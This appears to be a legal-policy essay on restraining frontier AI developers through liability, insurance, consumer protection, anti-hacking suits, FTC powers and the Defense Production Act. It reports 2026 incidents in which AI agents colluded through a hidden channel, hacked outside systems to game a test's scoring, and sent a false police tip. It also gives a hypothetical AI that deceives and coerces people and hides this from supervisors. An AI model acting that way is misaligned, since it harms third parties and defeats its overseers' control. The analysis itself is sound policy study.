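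Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018) that courts should drop the requirement that an activity be uncommon, because it exempts common activities such as hunting and construction from strict liability no matter how dangerous they are. The requirement may matter less for frontier AI than it first appears. Millions of people use chatbots, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a court could treat the training as uncommon.

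### When lawsuits work better than regulation

More than thirty years earlier, Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, had identified four conditions that help to decide whether a society should control a risk through lawsuits or through safety rules:

- whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk;
- whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full;
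- whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit;
- how much each system costs to run.

Liability has the advantage that frontier developers understand their models better than any government does. A company that must pay for accidents can look for the cheapest way to prevent them without waiting for an official to write a rule. But this advantage is smaller than it would be for a chemical plant, because developers do not know how to make very capable models reliable. Ramakrishnan adds that liability can discourage them from finding out, because a test that reveals a danger also leaves evidence that a claimant could use. He therefore calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse", and wants officials or neutral experts to check that developers investigate risks properly before anyone is hurt.

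Regulation has an advantage over liability when those who cause harm may escape a lawsuit. Victims cannot sue over an intrusion they don't know about, and in the Medicare case OpenAI told Services Australia about the break-in almost twelve weeks after it happened. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) gives the textbook correction, which is to raise the damages, so that an injurer who has to pay only half the time pays double. That can work for a polluter who is hard to trace, but no multiple would help after a catastrophe severe enough to close the courts.

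Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation. Lawsuits are expensive, and Shavell cites estimates that the system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. But those costs arise only when someone is harmed, while a regulator costs money every year. The saving is important when the alternative is to inspect millions of drivers, but minor for frontier AI, where a regulator would have only a few companies to supervise.

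### What a developer stands to lose

Liability's greatest weakness is that developers can't pay for damage that exceeds their assets. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's work carries a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. Damage on that scale has happened: *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil 2026) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. The expected loss is 0.001 × $10 trillion, or $10 billion a year. A developer with $300 billion in assets cannot lose more than that, so its expected liability is at most 0.001 × $300 billion, or $0.3 billion a year. Liability therefore gives the developer at most 3 percent of the incentive it should have to prevent the damage.

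*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the standard analysis of this problem. Let *x* be what a company spends on precautions, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm. Society is best off when *x + p(x)h* is as low as possible. Under strict liability, a company with enough money pays for both the precautions and the harm, so it minimises the same sum. A company whose assets, *y*, are smaller than the harm minimises *x + p(x)y* instead, and spends too little on precautions.

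The problem is less severe under negligence, because a company that has taken reasonable care owes nothing if an accident happens. Under strict liability, it would still have to pay. If a precaution would halve the risk in the example and courts regard it as part of reasonable care, the most each party would willingly spend on it is as follows.

| Whose costs and benefits count | Highest yearly cost at which the precaution is worthwhile |
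|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $5 billion |
| The developer, under negligence | $0.3 billion |
| The developer, under strict liability | $0.15 billion |

A precaution costing $1 billion a year would reduce expected harm to society by $5 billion, but the developer would reject it under either rule. Negligence also has a weakness not shown in the table. Courts judge how carefully a company acted, but seldom whether it should have run the project at all or done more safety research. Strict liability also makes the company account for the harm those choices could cause, but only up to the amount it can pay.

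The 3 percent figure describes only the incentive from liability. Executives also want to stay alive, keep their customers and avoid prison. If the $300 billion is the company's stock market value, it may overstate what the company could pay, since much of that value reflects expected profits that would disappear after a catastrophe. The developer's share of the harm shrinks as the harm grows. At $100 trillion, expected liability would be 0.3 percent of the expected loss, and for extinction the share is close to zero on any plausible valuation.

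Shavell concluded in 1984 that the law should directly constrain activities with significant hazards to health or the environment. He also found, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), that combining liability with regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators know too little and injurers often pay too little. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, gave tort law a similar supporting role in AI governance, mostly to fill gaps until regulation arrives.

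### Weil's remedy

Weil disagreed with them in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He accepted that existing tort law fails for very large harms, but argued that courts or legislatures could change it so that developers pay for a catastrophe before it happens. He would begin with strict liability, which would give developers a reason to look for new safety methods instead of just following established ones. When an AI system causes harm that the developer can afford to compensate, but in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that larger risk. These are paid on top of compensation, and courts normally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct.

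Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It fails to recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces others into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation totals $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which is awarded as punitive damages and split among the participants, giving each another $20 million.

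This addresses the problem of insolvency, because the company pays while it still has money. It also answers the objection that nobody can sue after extinction, provided that the danger causes smaller accidents first.

An award of $2 billion gives the developer the full incentive only if its risky deployment is certain to end in a lawsuit of this kind. Under Shavell's rule for injurers who sometimes escape liability, the award would have to be $20 billion if one such deployment in ten led to a lawsuit. If only one in a thousand did, it would have to be $2 trillion, and the developer would be judgment-proof again. Weil concedes that his scheme works badly if developers expect few warning shots, though he sees no strong reason to think they will be rare.

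The incidents of 2026 partly support him. Agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal without causing a catastrophe, so at least some dangerous behaviour appears early. But a system that behaved well until nobody could stop it would lead to no earlier lawsuits, which is one way case C might happen.

Liability could also lead developers to train away the small, embarrassing accidents that bring lawsuits, which would remove warnings without making a large accident less likely. For this reason, Weil would award punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. This restriction is sensible, but the jury would have to answer another hard technical question.

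Courts would have to award punitive damages without requiring malice or recklessness, and base them on harm that never occurred, for which Weil says there is no precedent. In his example the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation, but the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above a single-digit multiple would be constitutional. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route, and it would let developers know the rules in advance. A legislature can abolish the malice requirement, but it has less freedom over the size of awards because the Constitution limits it.

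The award also depends on the jury's estimate that the risk was 0.2 percent. If the jury had settled on 0.02 percent, the award would have been $200 million instead of $2 billion. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk rests on some estimate of its size, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. This is true, but some policies depend less on the estimate. A regulator can require a secure test environment without knowing whether the risk is 0.2 or 0.02 percent.

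Weil acknowledges other limits. A developer may move to a country that does not enforce American judgments, or a government may nationalise the industry. Courts also cannot trace every harm to its source. If Meta released a model openly, Chinese laboratories learned from it and OpenAI then cut corners to stay ahead, nobody could plausibly hold Meta liable for an accident at OpenAI. He therefore thinks open release may need direct regulation.

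### Insurers as regulators

Weil also wants developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor persuade its investors to put up enough capital could not deploy the model. The decision to deploy would no longer rest only with executives who may be reckless or too optimistic.

Shavell's 1986 paper explains when compulsory insurance works. A company will take the right precautions if the insurer can see them and price the policy accordingly. If the insurer can't see them, insurance makes the company less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Shavell imagines an electricity company worth $200 million that must buy a $1 billion policy for a nuclear plant. Once insured, it may skimp on staff training that the insurer can't observe, because the insurer will pay for any accident. Without insurance,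 it would at least have its own $200 million at stake.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines how insurers have behaved in other industries. Some wrote safety codes, audited their customers and paid for research. Others underpriced their policies to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Trout finds that insurance has considerable potential to make frontier developers more careful, because they are racing for market share, have overconfident founders and cannot keep all the benefits of their safety research to themselves.

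Trout doubts that the ordinary insurance market would realise this potential. He recommends compulsory cover for catastrophic risks only, preferably from a single specialist insurer that the developers own jointly, and would not let developers meet the requirement through their own insurance subsidiaries. He works for an AI insurance company, although he says it did not fund the research. His case rests on economic theory and on other industries, so his conclusions about frontier AI are reasoned predictions rather than measured results.

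Weil would aim the insurance requirement at smaller harms. In his 2026 article, he argues that an insurer has no reason to price an extreme catastrophe correctly, because it would go bankrupt too. He would have insurers cover losses they can pay, disclose their risk assessments, and leave the most extreme risks to public oversight. He expects this to reduce the extreme risks too, because secure testing and close monitoring of agents help prevent both small and large accidents. The Hugging Face break-in, which involved weakened safeguards and a containment failure, fits his argument well. A biological attack fits it less well, because a developer could have an excellent cybersecurity record and still sell a model that gives dangerous answers about viruses.

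Insurers may not want to cover AI risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes them as pulling back from AI, but it also shows that they can be influential. American towns adopt model building codes partly because insurers grade how strictly each town enforces them. Weil points out that insurers covered satellites before anyone had a record of satellite losses, and that they would charge more where the evidence is thin. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could also leave potential victims worse off, because it could raise the cost of insuring against injury by more than the added safety is worth.

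### The nuclear bargain

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor operators to buy insurance and in return capped their liability. Since 1975, operators have also had to help pay for damage from accidents at other companies' reactors. The insurance and these contributions together come to roughly $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide how to cover any damage beyond that.

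In 2024 Weil rejected the nuclear liability system as a model for AI. Regulators know how to make a reactor safe, so a cap on liability does little harm there. Nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI model safe, so he thought developers should bear the risk of a catastrophe. By 2026 he had taken up one part of the nuclear system, the shared contributions. Five developers worth $300 billion each could together pay $1.5 trillion, or 15 percent of a $10 trillion loss. The developer that caused the accident would still lose no more than its own $300 billion, so its incentive would hardly change, but its rivals would have good reason to watch it closely.

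A public backstop can compensate victims when damages exceed what private companies can pay. Weil cites the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the federal government shares the cost of extreme losses from terrorism, up to a total of $100 billion a year. On its own, such a backstop doesn't make developers careful, and it may make them less careful if they expect the government to pay for the damage.

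Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, tries to solve this by making the government the insurer of last resort and charging each developer a fee in advance, based on its risk. In the earlier example, the fee would be $10 billion a year. A developer with $300 billion could pay that, and halving the risk would save it $5 billion a year, the same amount society would save. To set the fee, officials would survey experts, including the developers, using a scoring method that rewards honest answers. The scheme removes the problem of insolvency but depends entirely on the risk estimate. If the true risk were 1 percent, the correct fee would be $100 billion a year, and the developer would probably have to stop.

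*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) suggests catastrophe bonds as another source of money. Investors earn interest in normal years and lose their capital if a specified disaster happens. The price of the bonds would show how risky investors think a developer is, though they too would be guessing about an event with no precedent.

### What legislators have done

The EU has gone furthest on product liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Claimants need not prove negligence, but they must still show a defect, damage and a causal link. Courts can order companies to hand over evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult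 to prove. Member states can also no longer cap a producer's total liability for identical defective items, as the 1985 directive allowed.

These changes would help the victims in case A, because the directive covers death and injury. They would help less in case B, because only individuals can claim, which rules out Hugging Face, and the rules do not apply to a model that the developer has only tested internally. The directive also normally excuses a company if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and a frontier developer might well argue this. Nor does the directive change the fact that a developer cannot pay damages beyond what would make it insolvent.

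A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made it easier to sue for negligence. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's law therefore still governs negligence claims.

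The AI LEAD Act, which U.S. senators introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective ones. The RISE Act, introduced in the Senate the same year, would instead protect developers who publish technical information about their models from some lawsuits over professionals' use of AI. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed private auditors. Weil wants Congress to add compulsory insurance to the bill, because auditors whom the developers choose and pay have a reason to be lenient.

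Some state legislators have offered protection from lawsuits as a reward for good practice. Connecticut's AI law of 2026 sets up a pilot program in which the state may approve up to five private certifiers, whose certification would help a company in court but not fully protect it. California's SB 813 proposed to shield certified developers from tort liability. Accounts of its outcome conflict. Weil wrote in July 2026 that the bill had failed, while reports in September said that it had become law. Weil objects to such shields because they encourage developers to do whatever earns the certificate, even if another precaution would reduce the risk more cheaply.

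## Can consumer protection and anti-hacking law restrain a developer?

A claim for damages makes a company pay for harm it has done. Under consumer protection and anti-hacking statutes, a court can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, which a company must obey however small its assets are. Legislators wrote these statutes with swindlers and human hackers in mind, but in the autumn of 2026 a federal agency, several states and a handful of nonprofit groups used them against AI developers, in many cases because the developers' agents had broken into other people's computers.

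### What the agents did

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, without the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged messages through a hidden channel, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face's servers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). METR, a research group that independently reviewed the incident, counted more than 70,000 messages and files and concluded that the attack served mainly to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI later wrote that agents could take "dangerous actions that no human directed" (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*).

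Other incidents then came to light. OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a library of software for programmers, in May and had entered the Australian Medicare portal in June. They had also visited the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, where OpenAI said they saw only public information, according to Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*.

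Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) recounts, from American press reports, that an Anthropic model also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder and that agents tried to fill in visa forms on the State Department's website. By late September the two companies were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of possible incidents.

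### A lawsuit without the victim

Hugging Face indicated that it would not sue, and in September the chip maker Nvidia announced that it would buy the company. Tyler Whitmer, the founder of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), then decided it was important that "somebody do it", according to the California Political Review. On 29 September his group sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The group is asking only for an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without authorisation, not for money.

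LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. That statute lets the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data sue, but LASST is neither and, as far as it knows, has never been hacked by an AI agent. It therefore sues under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and treats a breach of almost any other statute as unlawful.

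A private claimant under the Unfair Competition Law must also have lost money or property because of the practice. LASST argues that it had to divert staff and funds to deal with the hack. This argument is plausible in California. The state's Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organisation can sue if it spent staff time responding to a practice that threatened its existing mission, as long as that time was not spent preparing for the lawsuit. OpenAI can reply that a public interest law group that works on dangerous technology was only doing its ordinary job.

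### Why intent is the hard element

California's anti-hacking statute punishes someone who "knowingly" accesses a computer and takes data without permission. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intentional access. Some of its offences cover damage an intruder caused recklessly or even by accident, but only if the access was intentional.

A human hacker's intent is seldom in doubt, because people don't steal a password and copy a database by mistake. In the Hugging Face case, the agents planned the break-in, but a court can't convict software. The people who could be guilty had set up a test and had not chosen any of the real targets.

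LASST tries to close this gap by alleging both that the agents themselves acted "knowingly" and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

An anti-hacking claim over an AI agent's intrusion depends on whether a court will treat what the agent "knew" as the developer's knowledge. Courts already treat employees' knowledge as their company's, since a company has no mind of its own. If they did the same with software, almost every deliberate-looking intrusion by an agent would count as a knowing one, and a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution could still be liable. Judges will probably hesitate to do this, because it would be close to strict liability under a statute that also carries prison sentences.

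AB 316's ban on blaming an AI system's autonomy, now section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, may not solve the problem. A claimant still has to prove every element of the claim, and the company may still present evidence on causation and foreseeability. OpenAI could argue that LASST had not shown that anyone at the company knew about the attack, without claiming that the agents acted alone. A judge might treat that argument as a reworded version of the forbidden defence, but the section is less than a year old.

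The claim about employees depends on what they believed before the test. LASST points out that OpenAI disabled its safeguards and gave the agents tasks they could not solve in the intended way. This is good evidence of carelessness, but willful blindness requires more. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court defined it as believing that something is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. Under that definition, recklessness is not enough. An engineer who sincerely thought the test environment was sealed would not have been willfully blind, even if his reasons were poor.

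A similar break-in would be easier to prosecute now, because OpenAI knows what its agents can do. Under the old rule on dog bites, an owner was similarly liable only once he knew his dog was dangerous. Such a rule may be tolerable for dog bites and small break-ins, but it is little use if the first serious incident is a catastrophe.

The order LASST requests has the same weakness. It would bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers, so after another break-in OpenAI could again say it had not known. Whitmer hopes an injunction would push the industry to change how it develops models. An order listing specific safeguards would do that more directly, but a judge would have to choose them.

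LASST also argues, without relying on the hacking statute, that OpenAI acts unfairly by leaving other organisations to bear the costs of its unsafe decisions. California courts have used several definitions of unfairness and have not settled on one, so this claim is flexible but its outcome is hard to predict. OpenAI calls the whole suit "completely without merit", and nobody had reported a ruling by mid-November.

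### Public nuisance and a request for a freeze

A much bolder suit followed on 12 November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other nonprofit groups joined, targets Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Matthew Platkin, a former New Jersey attorney general, leads the case, and Whitmer is also one of the lawyers. The groups want the court to bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best. The practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

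Like LASST, the groups rely on the Unfair Competition Law and say they had to divert resources. They also argue that the companies violate California's public policy on nuisances. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as public health or the use of a road. The claimant must show that the defendant caused or contributed to the interference, but not that the defendant intended harm.

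Nuisance law fits a threat to everybody much better than hacking law does. A government can sue on the community's behalf without waiting for an injured individual to sue, and a court can order the defendant to remove the danger. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint decades earlier, when they knew it was poisonous. Other courts have read nuisance law more narrowly. Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021, refusing to extend nuisance law to the sale of a legal product.

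In those two cases, people had already fallen ill. Courts can stop a nuisance before it does damage, but they usually require proof that serious harm is highly probable. The groups rely heavily on statements by the companies' leaders. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes very badly at one in four, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Athrappully reports that the groups also cite Anthropic's filing with the securities regulator, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. Such statements show that the companies foresaw a danger, but not that a particular model, such as Meta's next one, would cause it.

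A judge may also be reluctant to rule, since California courts can decline unfair competition cases that would require them to set complex economic policy. The companies could point out that the state legislature passed a law on frontier models without including a freeze. Even a sympathetic judge would need a way to tell whether one model is more capable than another, and the order would not bind developers outside the case. None of the companies had filed a response when Bot Mutiny wrote about the suit on 13 November.

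### Reckless endangerment

The crime of reckless endangerment seems to fit catastrophic risk even better. In many American states, a person commits it by consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk of death or serious injury to others. Nobody has to be hurt, so a man who fires a gun into an occupied house is guilty even if he misses everyone. In New York, the offence is a felony if the conduct creates a grave risk of death and shows a depraved indifference to human life. California has no general offence of this kind.

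A prosecutor could use executives' warnings to show that they were aware of the risk. But the prosecutor would also have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a particular act, such as starting a particular training run, created a substantial danger to life. Amodei's one-in-four estimate concerns the future of AI as a whole, so it is weak evidence about any single run. The Hugging Face attack put no lives at risk, as far as anyone knows. Reckless endangerment would fit better if a developer released a model after its own tests showed that it gave reliable help with a biological weapon, which is a version of case A.

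### Florida's motion

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, started from something closer to case A. He sued five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman personally on 1 June, after prosecutors read the ChatGPT logs of the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. Uthmeier accuses OpenAI, in his *Complaint* (2026) and public statements, of selling as safe a product it knew to be dangerous. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the suit includes claims that the chatbot helped users plan killings and gave instructions to children who were considering suicide. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT is not responsible for the shooting.

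On 28 September, after the summer's break-ins, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models while the case runs, unless independent outsiders had approved the models and their safeguards. The motion also makes more usual consumer protection requests, such as ending minors' access to ChatGPT in Florida and stopping misleading statements about its accuracy. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, Uthmeier writes that OpenAI's leaders have asked the government "to tie them to the mast" and that he is answering their cry for help.

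Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* lists the legal grounds: deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, gross negligence, design defect, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The negligence and design claims need the same proof as in an ordinary suit for damages, and the nuisance claim needs much the same proof as in California. For deception, Uthmeier must show that OpenAI made statements or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers.

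Florida's consumer statute is easier to use than hacking law. According to OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*, it allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, meaning one where the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum would be $10 billion. The state also argues that it can get a temporary injunction by showing a clear legal right to one, which mainly means showing that it is likely to win. Private claimants normally have to show irreparable harm as well.

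The remedy does not fit the deception claim well. If OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT, a court can order it to tell the truth or stop selling the product to children. Honest advertising would end the deception without making the next model safer. OpenAI has also been fairly open about extreme risks, and Uthmeier uses this openness against it. According to Tom's Hardware, he quotes Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, who warned of "a meaningful risk" that people could soon lose control of AI permanently, with disastrous results. Although that quotation supports a claim that OpenAI is careless, it weakens any claim that the company hides the danger.

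Geography is a further problem. Tom's Hardware notes that the injunction provision Uthmeier cites applies statewide, while much of the development he wants to stop takes place elsewhere. A court can sometimes order a company to change what it does in another state, but the Constitution limits a state's power to regulate conduct beyond its borders. A Florida judge could much more easily restrict the sale of ChatGPT in Florida than the training of its successor in California. The judge would also have to decide who the independent outsiders are and what standard they should apply, since the consumer statute specifies neither.

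OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Uthmeier won a full four-year term on 3 November, so he will remain in charge of the case (Brutus and Staletovich, 2026, *In Palm Beach County, Republican James Uthmeier celebrates victory*). The motion was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI had voluntarily paused the training of its most capable models three days before Uthmeier filed it.

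### The other states

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October in courts across the country. They allege that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the states want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. There is no agreed test for this alignment, so such an order could amount to a ban, or it could let OpenAI continue by passing a test it had designed itself.

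State attorneys general have also opened formal investigations into rogue agents, according to The National Law Review's *Rogue AI Agents Probed*. An investigation can be useful even without a lawsuit, because an attorney general can usually demand documents before deciding whether a company broke the law.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating the whole industry. In mid-October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Infobae, citing Axios. On 26 October it ordered Anthropic executives to testify. It had taken no formal action against either company by 4 November.

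Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. For deception the FTC would need a misleading claim, for example that a company's test environments were secure. For unfairness it must pass a three-part test that Congress wrote into the statute in 1994:

1. The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
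3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

The unfairness standard doesn't require intent, which makes the FTC's route through case B the most promising one. The agency has long treated poor data security as unfair, and a federal appeals court confirmed in 2015 that it could do so, in a case against the hotel company Wyndham. OpenAI's position is different because its own agents were the intruders, but a careless test can injure a hacked company's customers just as a careless hotel can injure its guests. Those customers can't protect themselves against somebody else's experiment. Hacking tests do have benefits, which matter under the third part of the standard, because they reveal what a model can do. But the FTC would be challenging poor containment, not the tests, and OpenAI would struggle to name a benefit of poor containment other than lower cost and greater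 speed.

The first part of the unfairness test is harder to meet. The 2026 incidents did little damage, and the FTC would have to find consumers who were harmed or were likely to be. A catastrophe would cause enormous injury but might be improbable. In its 2016 case against the medical laboratory LabMD, the FTC argued that a practice could be "likely" to cause injury if the chance was low but the potential harm was large. A federal appeals court doubted this reading when it put the FTC's order on hold. If the reading is wrong, a one-in-a-thousand chance of mass death may fall outside the test.

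The same court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD in 2018 because the order required a reasonable security programme without defining one. An order against a frontier developer would therefore have to name specific safeguards, and the agency would have to know which ones work. The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice, only for breaking the order that follows.

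### Is enforcement enough?

The US administration holds that existing law is enough. President Trump wrote in September that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies "will rein things in if we have to", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, objects to treating AI systems as people, saying that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He has also warned that developers may be liable when their agents attack outside systems during tests.

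Ferguson's argument has some force, because a special legal category for rogue AI could let developers blame the AI. But his claim that the logs showed the systems following instructions is only partly right. OpenAI told its agents to do well in a hacking test, but nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI is responsible for carelessness, but hacking law punishes intent.

The five questions give the administration's position more support than its critics tend to admit.

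| Law | Acts before harm? | Reaches training and internal use? | Protects a public with no identified victim? | Obtains the developer's evidence? | Sanction matters when the loss exceeds the developer's assets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-hacking statutes | Rarely, since someone must first break in or try to | Yes | Prosecutors can act for the public, but there must be a target | Through a warrant or a lawsuit | Yes, if executives risk prison |
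| California's Unfair Competition Law | Yes, by injunction | Yes, if it is a business practice | Yes, but private claimants must have lost money or property | Through a lawsuit | Yes, if the court grants an injunction in time |
| Florida's consumer statute | Yes, by injunction | Doubtful, especially outside Florida | Yes, the attorney general sues for the public | Yes | Yes, but only in Florida |
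| Public nuisance | Yes, if harm is highly probable | Yes | Yes | Through a lawsuit | Yes, if the court grants an injunction in time |
| FTC unfairness | Yes, if injury is likely | Probably | Yes | Yes, on demand | Yes, if the order is specific |

General rules have other advantages. They don't require anyone to predict in 2026 which precautions will matter in 2030. The FTC does not need to define a frontier model or choose a threshold of computing power, and it can act against a small company with a dangerous model as easily as against OpenAI. Whitmer similarly thinks the hacking statute covers other incidents and other companies as much as the attack on Hugging Face.

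The obvious objection is that the legal response came late. LASST sued eleven weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and the FTC sent its demands about two weeks after that. Outsiders learned about the May attack on RubyGems only after July, so no authority could treat it as a warning. Even the authorities already watching OpenAI did not prevent the break-in. The FTC had asked the company in 2023 how it developed its models, and had taken early steps in its present inquiry before OpenAI disclosed the July attack. Florida had sued the company in June. Neither had checked the test environment, because these laws gave them no routine reason to do so.

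Supporters of enforcement can argue that penalties after one incident prevent the next. Most law works this way, and it may well work in case B, where the damage is limited and the company survives to learn from it. In case A, an injunction could keep a dangerous model off the market, but only if someone outside the company found the danger before a terrorist did. In case C, a judge would have to act before the developer lost control. No American court has yet accepted the kind of evidence available at that point as a reason to stop a training run.

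Enforcement also depends on who holds office. The Indian Express describes Ferguson's FTC as less aggressive towards business and aligned with the president's priorities, and the president has promised only to encourage AI. A different administration could use the same powers to demand far more, which leaves developers unsure what the law requires of them. Even Uthmeier, who has pushed existing law about as far as any official, called in September for new legislation that would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in criminal activity.

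## Can national security powers fill the gap?

A state attorney general has to persuade a judge before stopping a training run, but a president can give companies orders under several national security statutes without going to court. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used one of these statutes to make Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models within hours. Congress wrote the statutes to supply armies, keep technology away from foreign enemies, impose sanctions and protect government computers, and each covers part of what a frontier developer does.

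### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act dates from 1950, the first year of the Korean War. It lets the president make companies put defense orders ahead of other orders, allocate materials and facilities, and demand information from industry. During the Covid pandemic, the first Trump administration used it to have General Motors make ventilators.

The Act is easy to invoke because the president, or an official acting for him, usually only has to judge that a step would serve the national defense, which Congress has widened to include protecting critical infrastructure. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have turned it into a general tool for intervening in the economy.

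Courts seldom block a president's use of the Act. The Act exempts its regulations from the usual procedure for making federal rules, and judges cannot review a president's reasons as they would an agency's. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or goes beyond the statute. In 1952 the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills because Congress had not authorised it.

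President Biden used the Defense Production Act to demand information from AI developers. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required them to report training runs above 10^26 operations, a threshold California later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as genomes, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Developers also had to report their safety test results and how they protected their models from theft. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reports that the government was preparing to put the safety test requirement into effect in January 2024. The order required developers to report dangerous results but not to act on them. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

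A president could arguably go further and give the military first claim on a developer's computing power, which would indirectly stop a training run. No president is known to have tried this.

The Act could also help developers who want to slow down. On 11 June 2026, Trump found conditions that "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. He was concerned with munitions, but the Act's finding that lets competitors make agreements under government supervision, with a defence against antitrust claims, is worded the same way. Amodei's proposed limits on the pace of progress might need such a defence. It is unclear whether a slowdown counts as helping the national defense.

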